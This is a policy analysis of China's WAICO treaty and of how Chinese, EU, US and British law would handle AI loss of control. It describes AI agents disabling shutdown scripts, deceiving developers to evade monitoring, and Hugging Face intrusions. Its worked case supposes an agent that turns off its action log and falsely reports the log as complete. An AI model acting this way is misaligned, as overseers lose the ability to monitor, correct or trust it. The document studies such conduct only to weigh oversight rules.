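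Three days after the signing, Xinhua listed WAICO's main areas of work, with no separate heading for safety. WAICO would give priority to capacity-building through training, joint research, technical cooperation and policy exchanges. It would also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage them to use AI throughout their economies. It would support the UN's role and help carry out the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement of 2024.

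Xinhua adds that joining will not bring "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. This wording allows for necessary constraints, but neither Xinhua nor the ministry describes a duty to test models, report accidents or hold back dangerous releases. Going by these official accounts, WAICO's agreement is a treaty that sets up an organisation, and a country could join without changing how its companies build AI.

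The agreement also covers WAICO's internal structure, decision-making procedures and membership terms. The official summaries don't explain how members vote, who pays or how many ratifications the agreement needs before it takes effect. The voting and funding rules will affect how much influence China has. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched a decade earlier, China has about 26% of the votes, and major decisions need 75%, so it can block them alone. A rule of one vote per country would give China much less formal power in WAICO, although it would still have plenty of influence as host if it paid most of the budget.

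China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. Its decision is a single sentence approving what Wang had signed. China was the first founding member to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

Russia followed within two weeks. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement, as Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported on 18 November. The decree requires Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, so China probably keeps the official record of who has joined.

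WAICO was still not fully running in November, although Xi had announced in July that it had come into being. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post that relays a briefing by the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, says the ministry promised to work towards WAICO's "physical operation". Months of ratification after a political launch are normal for an international organisation, but they mean that nobody can yet judge WAICO by its work.

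Some lawyers have imagined a much stronger organisation. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law site, built on China's 2025 proposal to outline a WAICO that would have authority to harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance and help transfer technology. Its model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which spreads peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites.

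Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept IAEA inspections, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. WAICO offers access to AI, but the official accounts of it include no promise of restraint in exchange. China could add such a bargain later, for example by giving the most advanced help only to members that test their models. But it would be hard to persuade governments to accept this after telling them that joining brings no unnecessary limits.

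### Who has joined

AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts the first signatories by region, and the counts add up to 28. China was probably the 29th. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that five more countries signed on 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) adds Georgia and Tanzania on the same day and Dominica the day before. The table combines these accounts with the names the foreign ministry and RCC give for 16 July.

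| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China and 12 others, among them Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | 10 countries | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

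These add up to 37, but Guo counted 38 founding members in November. Either another country signed in the meantime or the original 29 did not include China.

No member of the G7 or the European Union was among the first 29 signatories. *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), describes the 29 as countries of the Global South, although Russia, Belarus and Serbia don't fit that label well. Many governments came to Shanghai without signing. The conference that opened the next day drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

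WAICO's membership limits what it could do about loss of control, even if its members wanted strict rules. The UN panel found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%. A WAICO rule on training frontier models would therefore not cover about three-quarters of that capacity. China could regulate its own developers without an international organisation.

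Many WAICO members seem to be taking offers from both China and the West, so it would be a mistake to see them as a Chinese bloc. According to Xinhua's summary, membership doesn't affect cooperation with third parties. Kazakhstan sent its deputy prime minister to sign the WAICO agreement weeks after joining Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on chip and AI supply chains. Brazil, which also signed, had been one of France's guests at the G7 summit in June. The members also disagree on autonomous weapons, where Brazil wants binding negotiations that Russia has blocked.

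### The plans released alongside WAICO

At the Shanghai conference, China's planning agency published an action plan for international cooperation on AI in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance. It also released a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries. The plan promises "global public scientific goods" for the Global South, according to Johanna Costigan, who edits DigiChina. Its subjects overlap considerably with WAICO's priorities, and the planning agency has influence over investment that the foreign ministry lacks. The plan may therefore matter more than WAICO's own budget in determining what members receive.

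The cyberspace regulator's initiative on AI agents is much more closely related to loss of control. Costigan writes that it has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". This applies China's principle about national systems to the technology that most worries its own standards committee. Agents are a hard test for that principle, because an agent can do damage in one country while whoever is responsible for it is in another, beyond the reach of the first country's rules.

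Samm Sacks of the think tank New America attended sessions on agents at the Shanghai conference. She says some people asked whether an agent should have legal status or liability, and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from the factory until they are taken out of service. Others asked whether agents from different countries could work together, and under what technical standards.

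WAICO could probably do the most for safety without a new treaty by setting standards for AI agents. If members agreed that every agent must identify its operator and obey a common stop signal, companies that wanted to sell agents in Brazil or Indonesia, including American companies, would have a commercial reason to comply. The standard wouldn't help against an agent that had learned to ignore the signal, so somebody would still have to test for that. WAICO could also make matters worse if its standards conflicted with those of the international bodies that China told countries to use in its 2025 Action Plan.

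### Public good, counterweight or export route

Chinese officials and state media present WAICO as a service to countries that the AI boom has left behind. *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026), from the state broadcaster CGTN, calls it a response to the Global South. This reading has considerable merit. Most countries have no frontier laboratory and little computing power, and many of their governments and businesses can't afford American companies' prices. Costigan thinks that China's promise to protect such countries from exclusion probably matters more to their leaders than to officials in Washington, who are not its target audience.

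Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. Tanner and colleagues similarly say that China aims to build an alternative set of institutions. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, compares the rivalry behind WAICO to the Cold War rivalry between Washington and Moscow, and points to the influence a country gains by setting the world's norms for AI. The G7's absence fits this reading but doesn't prove it, because Western governments might have stayed away from any organisation based in Shanghai.

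Schaefer also sees WAICO as a way of moving developing countries onto China's AI "stack", meaning the chips, cloud services, models and applications that work together. Free Chinese models are popular around the world, and she thinks they give China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on the rest of its technology. Xinhua's description of WAICO as a place for matching supply with demand supports her view, since China has by far the most AI to sell among the known members.

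Open-weight models are less certain to make a country dependent on China than older exports such as telephone networks. A ministry that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it even if relations with Beijing deteriorate, whereas an American company can cut off access to a closed model that it rents out over the internet. The ministry may still need Chinese engineers for support and later versions of the model for security fixes, and a government that also bought Chinese chips and cloud services would find it much harder to switch suppliers.

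All three readings can be true at once. A training course in Shanghai could teach an official from Togo something useful, increase China's standing at the UN and introduce the official to Chinese suppliers. American aid programmes have often worked in much the same way. WAICO's spending should eventually show which purpose matters most to China. If it pays for independent testing laboratories and lets members buy from anyone, the public-good reading will look stronger. A budget spent mostly on installing Chinese systems would support Schaefer's view of WAICO as an export route.

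None of these motives has much to do with loss of control. Chinese officials argue that fragmented governance makes AI more dangerous, but most of what they have offered through WAICO would spread the technology more widely. That could still be worth doing for its economic and medical benefits, but it would reduce the danger only if WAICO also spread the ability to test and stop AI systems. Official accounts treat this as a minor part of the organisation's work, if they mention it at all.

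Schaefer doubts that WAICO will achieve much without a broader range of members, noting that China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology have had limited success. China had more success outside technology with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Britain, France, Germany and Italy joined as founding members although Washington had discouraged its allies from joining. WAICO drew no comparable group of Western governments, even though its reported duties are lighter.

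### China's reply to its critics

Chinese officials deny that WAICO is a rival to existing institutions. When they proposed it in 2025, they called the UN the main channel and the new organisation a "useful supplement", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. They also said that it would be open and inclusive and that each member could develop AI according to its own circumstances. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that in June 2026, a month before the signing, China was still inviting all parties to join. Guo repeated the invitation after ratification.

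Guterres's presence at the signing gives some support to the claim that WAICO supplements the UN, as does the decision to base WAICO's work partly on the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted together. But WAICO could gradually replace the UN's Dialogue. Unlike the Dialogue, it has a headquarters, a willing host and a permanent purpose. If the Assembly let the Dialogue lapse after 2027, governments that wanted a regular meeting on AI might end up meeting in Shanghai by default.

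China's promise of equality is harder to defend. Costigan points out that China's claim to belong to the developing world becomes less convincing as its economic power grows. She also doubts that China would put equality and diversity ahead of its own political preferences, and gives Taiwan as an example. Taiwan is building a language model from its own government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models. Such a project would seem to fit China's principles in any country China recognised, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's.

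## What each side requires of its own AI developers

A government can regulate its own developers without a treaty, so its domestic law is a good measure of how much it will demand. This section compares only what each side legally requires companies that build frontier models to do to prevent loss of control.

Most AI law covers matters other than dangerous capabilities. Content rules, for example, govern what a model tells or shows people, such as banned political speech or fake images, so a company could obey all of them and still release an agent that nobody can reliably stop. A rule on dangerous capabilities would address what the model can do, such as breaking into a server or switching off the software that monitors it.

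### China's content rules

In July 2023, seven Chinese agencies issued the country's main rules for chatbots, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (English text from AGORA, 2023). They cover anyone who offers the mainland public a service that generates text, images, audio or video. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", keep out material that incites subversion or separatism, and take steps against discrimination. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

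Services that could sway public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the cyberspace regulator. The legal site Lawfare describes this registration as a condition of entering the market and reports that 748 services had completed it by the end of 2025. Each applicant submits a self-assessment of more than 100 pages.

The tests behind those assessments mostly cover content. Under TC260's 2024 technical guidance, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those it should. China's first national standards on AI security, which followed in 2025, also focus on current harms rather than frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. A model that would disable a shutdown script could still pass the content tests, because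 they do not check for that behavior.

The 2023 measures also exempt research, development and internal use, as long as the company doesn't offer the service to the public. A laboratory could let an agent write its software for months before the measures applied. This leaves a serious gap in protection against loss of control, because an agent can do damage before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

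Some of Beijing's advisers on AI law see the exemption as a strength. In a 2025 *Science* article, summarised by AI Safety in China, Chinese legal scholars and staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek argued that exempting research and open-source releases had helped innovation. They still recommended more caution with frontier models, because criminals could misuse open ones in extreme ways.

### Cybersecurity law and ethics committees

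China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Its new Article 20, on AI, places duties only on the state, which is to support research, build computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring. AI Safety in China calls the article a policy signal that creates no new obligations for developers.

The law's general articles are more useful. In CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), Article 24 requires providers of network products and services to act immediately when they discover security defects, vulnerabilities "or other risks". They must fix the problem, tell users and report it to the authorities. Article 27 requires network operators to write emergency plans and report incidents.

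An AI company that runs an online service is a network operator, so these duties apply to it. But the law defines cybersecurity as keeping networks stable and data safe, which clearly covers an agent that attacks a hospital's server but may not cover one that deceives its developers in a laboratory. Article 25 requires certain network equipment and security products to pass certification or testing before sale, but the law has no equivalent test for a frontier model's behaviour.

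China has also done some emergency planning for AI. In September 2025 TC260 published a practice guide that sorts incidents into four levels of severity and covers harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. It recommends response teams, drills, automated alerts and reports to regulators. AI Safety in China found no mention of loss of control in the guide. Still, a team that has practised suspending a chatbot after a data leak would be better prepared to suspend an AI agent that was acting outside human control.

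The Chinese rules that come closest to addressing the loss of human control are about research ethics. The industry ministry and nine other agencies issued them on 3 April 2026, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes a full translation. Project leaders must apply to their organisation's own ethics committee before starting a project that may threaten, for example, public order, life or health. In the application, they must explain the algorithms, testing methods, risks and emergency plan.

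The committee then has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. Among other things, it considers whether users can "control, guide, and intervene" in the system's basic operation. If the risks change later, the project leader must promptly tell the committee, which can suspend or end the work. The committee also reviews each approved project, generally at least once a year.

Unlike the 2023 measures, these rules apply to laboratory research. Their weakness is that the committee belongs to the company. The rules require that it can work independently, but its members may have to stop their employer's most valuable product. Government-organised experts check the committee's decision only for projects on an official list. According to Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science and technology activities*, the list includes highly autonomous decision systems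 used where safety or health is at risk. A general-purpose coding agent might not be covered, even though it could do more damage than many listed systems.

### Agents, exports and the law China has promised

In May 2026, three Chinese agencies issued guidelines that divide an AI agent's decisions into three kinds: those only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those the agent may make by itself. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may operate and can require registration, testing and recalls. Agents for office work and entertainment would be subject mainly to self-assessment and industry rules, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026).

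China's guidelines on AI agents seem to contain few, if any, duties that a company could breach today. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them guidelines, and in several places the agencies only undertake to study or explore a measure. One such measure is a system for evaluating the security of agents, which a regulator would need before it could make testing compulsory.

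Geopolitechs also explains why many Chinese experts are less worried than American ones about agents escaping control. They think the alarming scenarios depend on an agent having unlimited resources and permissions, whereas people can cap its computing power and spending, restrict its access and shut it down. This is a fair reply to some scenarios, but it is less convincing for an agent that tampers with those restrictions.

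Independent testing was still largely optional in September 2026. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, The Straits Times reports, but China, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities had begun building a safety benchmark for large models in July, though the concerns behind it included data leaks and hallucinations. A standards body has proposed eight new standards for agents after identifying 11 threats, Concordia AI reports.

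After Xi's speech in Shanghai, Kendra Schaefer predicted in DigiChina's forum that China would test models' capabilities more before release and tighten the rules on what companies may release. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu called China's existing requirements for foundation models (general models that companies build applications on) "modest".

China may soon have more power over its developers' releases abroad. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and agents. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the controls would cover transferring a model overseas or installing it on foreign servers, but not using one through a website or app. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had already completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas.

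A government could use such controls to stop the release of a dangerous open-weight model, but Chinese officials also seem to want to keep valuable technology at home. In discussing the idea with companies in July, they considered making the theft or leak of model technology an offence under the National Security Law, according to RANE's *China* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that China may grade open-weight models by risk, which would fit a safety purpose better.

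A general AI law could fill many of these gaps. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to PolicyCN's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. In November the planning agency promised to speed up the work and to set safety standards for an AI system's whole life. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) notes that reports of the plan gave no timetable. The standards would cover development, which the 2023 measures leave out, but they would bind companies only if the government made them mandatory.

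Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of a high-risk AI system, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Concordia AI reports that Zhou acknowledges there is no consensus among Chinese lawyers that the country needs a comprehensive AI law now.

A law requiring AI companies to test for loss of control and report the results would help even China's government, which can stop a company without much legal argument. In November 2020, it halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. But officials can only stop a danger they know about, and without a duty to test and report, only the company would know.

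### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to meet them for models that were already on the market.

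A Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets out the details. It lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists deception and self-replication as possible sources. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk they will accept and what evidence would show that a model stays within that limit. They also give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time they release it.

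Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers loss of control, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show another way that it does.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

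Tanner and colleagues report that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the EU completed in 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. These duties cover particular uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or running critical infrastructure, and are separate from the duties on frontier models. The delay is somewhat relevant to loss of control because one of the postponed duties is to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee and stop them.

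European law therefore deals with loss of control more directly than Chinese law does, but it also relies heavily on the developer's judgement. The company decides how much risk is acceptable, runs most of the tests, writes the report and needs no approval before release. The Commission has to find and prove any failing afterwards, which takes experts who could earn far more at the companies they would be checking.

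### The United States

American federal policy on frontier models relies mainly on developers' cooperation. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a classified process for deciding which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or approval.

Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't mention testing, so it is unclear what officials would do with those 30 days beyond identifying a covered model. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models for the Commerce Department, but the institute it belongs to has only a consultative role. The centre has separate voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft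 and xAI.

Washington can block a model even though it doesn't require developers to have a licence. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, RANE reports. China's proposed controls would be narrower in one respect, since foreigners could still use Chinese models online. But export controls are poorly suited to preventing loss of control, because they restrict who may use a model without requiring it to behave safely. An agent that escaped from an American data centre could harm Americans as easily as foreigners.

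The states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. China's 2023 measures exempt internal use.

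California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is unusually specific about loss of control. It includes a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Companies don't have to report this if it happened in a test designed to provoke it. The exception encourages developers to look for bad behaviour, since they would probably run fewer such tests if they had to report every deception they provoked. However, it also means that California may not learn about some of the most revealing results.

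New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's. The version legislators first passed would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois has also legislated on AI, so a company that sells nationwide may have to comply with several states' laws.

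The Trump administration wants a single national policy instead. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers for a bill that would override many of them. But in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A president cannot repeal a state's law by executive order, so the duties California imposes on developers stand unless Congress or a court removes them.

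### Britain

Britain has some of the best government testers but very little law for them to apply. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but by early 2026 it had not introduced a bill. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory power to demand a model or delay its release.

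This arrangement has worked better than it might sound, because companies get free expert testing and the institute sees models that a hostile regulator might not see. Its weakness is that developers can withdraw when the results become inconvenient for them, even though the public most needs the results then.

### A worked case

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $20 billion is two weeks from releasing a new agent. During ordinary trials, its engineers notice that the agent switched off the program that records its actions, finished its task and reported that the recording was complete. It has not accessed any outside computer, and nobody has been hurt. The company operates in all of these places, and its model exceeds every threshold.

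In China, the project leader would have to report the changed risk promptly to the company's ethics committee if the project fell under the 2026 ethics rules. The committee could suspend the work. Whether the company would also have to tell the government is less certain. If the behaviour counted as a security defect in a network product, Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law would require a prompt report, and separate rules from 2021 give companies two days to report a software vulnerability. But the company could argue that an unreleased agent isn't yet a product and that its misconduct isn't a vulnerability.

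The cyberspace regulator could still block the public release by withholding registration, but it might never learn of the problem from a self-assessment that concentrates on content. A company that broke Article 24 and refused to correct the violation would face a fine of up to RMB 500,000, about $74,000. The maximum rises to RMB 10 million, about $1.5 million, for exceptionally severe damage such as disabling the main functions of critical infrastructure. Losing permission to operate would cost this company far more than a fine.

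In the European Union, the finding would probably not be a "serious incident", because nobody has suffered serious harm. A company that had signed the code would still have to include the finding in its loss-of-control assessment and describe that assessment in its report to the AI Office. If the remaining risk exceeded the level the company had said it would accept, the company would have to fix the agent before releasing it. The Commission could restrict or withdraw the model later. This company's maximum fine would be 3% of $20 billion, or $600 million.

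In the United States, Order 14409 would not require the company to tell the federal government anything. The company could offer early access, and officials might discover the problem themselves. Whether California would require a report is harder to predict. The agent lied about its monitoring during ordinary work, so the exception for deliberate tests wouldn't apply. The company would have 15 days to inform the state's Office of Emergency Services if the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if it put lives in imminent danger. The company would be the first to judge whether the episode met either threshold, and it has an obvious interest in the answer. California could seek up to $1 million for each violation but could not use this law to stop the release.

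In Britain, the company could tell the AI Security Institute or keep quiet.

China's law would be much stricter if the agent had also broken into another company's network and caused substantial damage. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give most network operators no more than four hours to report a fairly serious cybersecurity incident. The EU's code allows up to five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and California would normally allow 15. Before an agent causes such damage, however, the EU demands more of its developer.

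The table covers the original case, in which the agent has harmed nobody.

| Legal system | Who must be told, and by when | Who can block release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The company's ethics committee, promptly, if the ethics rules apply; the government only if the behaviour counts as a security defect | The ethics committee; the cyberspace regulator, by withholding registration | About $74,000 for refusing to correct an Article 24 breach; about $1.5 million if exceptional damage follows |
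| European Union | The AI Office, normally by release, if the company has signed the code | No prior approval; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| United States, federal | Nobody under Order 14409 | Nobody under the order; the Commerce Department can block foreign access | None for declining to give early access |
| California | The Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, if the risk of catastrophe is materially higher | Nobody under this law | $1 million per violation |
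| New York, from January 2027 | A state office, within 72 hours, if the case meets the law's definition of an incident | Nobody under this law | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Britain | Nobody under the voluntary testing arrangement | Nobody under that arrangement | None for refusing a test |

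## What Western governments want from international rules

Western governments disagree about international AI rules at least as much as about domestic ones. The European Union has ratified a binding AI treaty, the United States rejects international control of AI, and Britain has focused mainly on shared science and voluntary declarations. None has proposed a treaty to limit what frontier developers may build.

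### Why Washington rejects global governance

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, said at a UN Security Council debate on 24 September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025).

Some of his reasons were economic. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that broad overregulation stifles innovation and that "dealmaking and diplomacy" can spread the benefits of AI instead. He also argued that overregulation encourages centralisation, which makes someone more likely to use AI for "tyranny and conquest". On this view, a world AI regulator could itself be dangerous. He appealed to national sovereignty and put "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations he thinks hold back progress.

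The administration also distrusts the international bodies. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, the White House complained in its July 2025 action plan that many of these bodies' efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over the bodies. The plan made countering that influence a goal. CSIS points out that Kratsios tried to do this by reducing the bodies' role rather than leading them, which leaves China with less opposition inside them.

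Earlier administrations, including Trump's first, were more willing to join international AI initiatives. Washington endorsed AI principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2019, and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Joe Biden's administration then sponsored the UN's first AI resolution and signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe's AI treaty. But it didn't seek strict international law either. Its negotiators pushed for the treaty to be less strict with private companies, and it tightened controls on chip exports to China during the same years.

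AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Kratsios again rejected global governance at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. He offered "real AI sovereignty" as the alternative, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He had told the Security Council that allies could build "sovereign AI ecosystems" with American technology. Four months after the summit, the Commerce Department showed the limits of that independence when it blocked foreign use of Anthropic's models.

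The United States nevertheless joined the New Delhi summit's declaration the day after Kratsios spoke, so his "total" rejection evidently allows texts that create no duties or new authority.

### The coalitions Washington prefers

Pax Silica is the main American alternative to UN governance. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Britain was among the founders, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. Ten more partners joined in June 2026, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, bringing the total to 24 by Tanner and colleagues' count. The EU joined for supply-chain security and opportunities for European business, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

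Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* relays criticism that the group is unfocused, centred on the United States and missing important countries such as Canada and Mexico. The group has at least some money to spend. Tanner and colleagues describe a planned platform that would check where chips and minerals came from and speed up their shipment, starting with Panama's ports and customs authorities. The platform is meant for trade, but similar records could help governments find out where advanced chips end up.

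At the same June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI policy. They say they want a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and will explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack" (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. That slightly overstates it, because the signatories only "support", "aim" and "seek", and none would have to repeal a safety law. The statement does not mention AI systems escaping human control.

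The American offer and WAICO both promise partners technology, investment and growth, and neither requires partners to test dangerous models.

China is not in Pax Silica, but it accepted an American-led text in the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. G20 innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September 2026. In a joint statement, they called on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions" (G20, 2026).

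In *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), the ministers say governments should rely on existing regulators for each sector where appropriate, write new rules only to fill gaps, and consider what they lose by adopting a technology late. They also say international cooperation should be voluntary. Neither document mentions loss of control.

TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that the G20 principles favour rules about demonstrated harms over rules about hypothetical ones. The wording is more flexible than that, because ministers also agreed to update rules when "evolving technical capabilities" show that the old ones no longer fit. A government worried about AI agents that disable shutdown scripts could cite that clause to support a stricter law.

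The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents the G20 statement as the start of an American answer to WAICO, but China helped to write the statement. China's consent was probably more than a formality, because it objected to parts of a separate G20 finance statement, as MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports. China agreed to a text that leaves AI policy to each country less than seven weeks after Xi called for a global framework "at an early date". The two positions are compatible, given how much weight China puts on sovereignty, but a government determined to get binding rules would have had reason to object.

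### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a 46-country body separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI (Council of Europe, 2026). A framework convention sets general duties and leaves most of the detail to national law or later agreements.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty (2024) applies to AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States must apply its principles to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. They must also assess and reduce risks, require tests "where appropriate" before a system is first used, and consider banning uses they find incompatible with human rights.

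States have much more freedom in how they address risks from other private companies, including most frontier developers. A state can apply the treaty's principles to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. An explanatory report from the Council of Europe (2024) says that voluntary measures may be enough, so a state can fulfil its binding duty to address the risks without imposing binding rules on any company. The EU has said it will use its AI Act, Norway will apply the treaty's principles to companies, and Ukraine has chosen other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

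The treaty gives states even more freedom on national security. They need not apply it to AI activities that protect their national security interests, even if a private company carries them out, although the activities must still comply with international law. The treaty doesn't cover national defence at all. A system with both security and civilian uses remains covered for the civilian ones, so the security clause is not quite the "blanket exemption" that Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls it. But governments could still keep some of the most dangerous AI out of the treaty by treating it as a security matter.

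The treaty never mentions loss of control. Its closest provision requires "adequate transparency and oversight", which the explanatory report says should include effective human oversight. A lawyer might argue that states must also assess the risk of an AI system nobody can stop, because it threatens the right to life. But the treaty exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It might cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because their test affected an outside company, but it probably would not cover a model that deceived its developers inside a sealed laboratory.

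States must still share relevant information about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks discovered during research. A regulator that learned of a dangerous laboratory test result could therefore have a reason to warn its counterparts abroad.

The treaty's enforcement is light, with no inspectors or fines. Each state appoints a domestic body to oversee compliance and reports to a conference of members within two years. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. A state can leave a few months after giving notice.

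The treaty was also not yet in force in late October 2026. It had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU, but the Dutch Treaty Database listed only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The treaty needs five, so four more are necessary, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (the EU is not one). Even if all four came in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027. American ratification looks unlikely under Trump.

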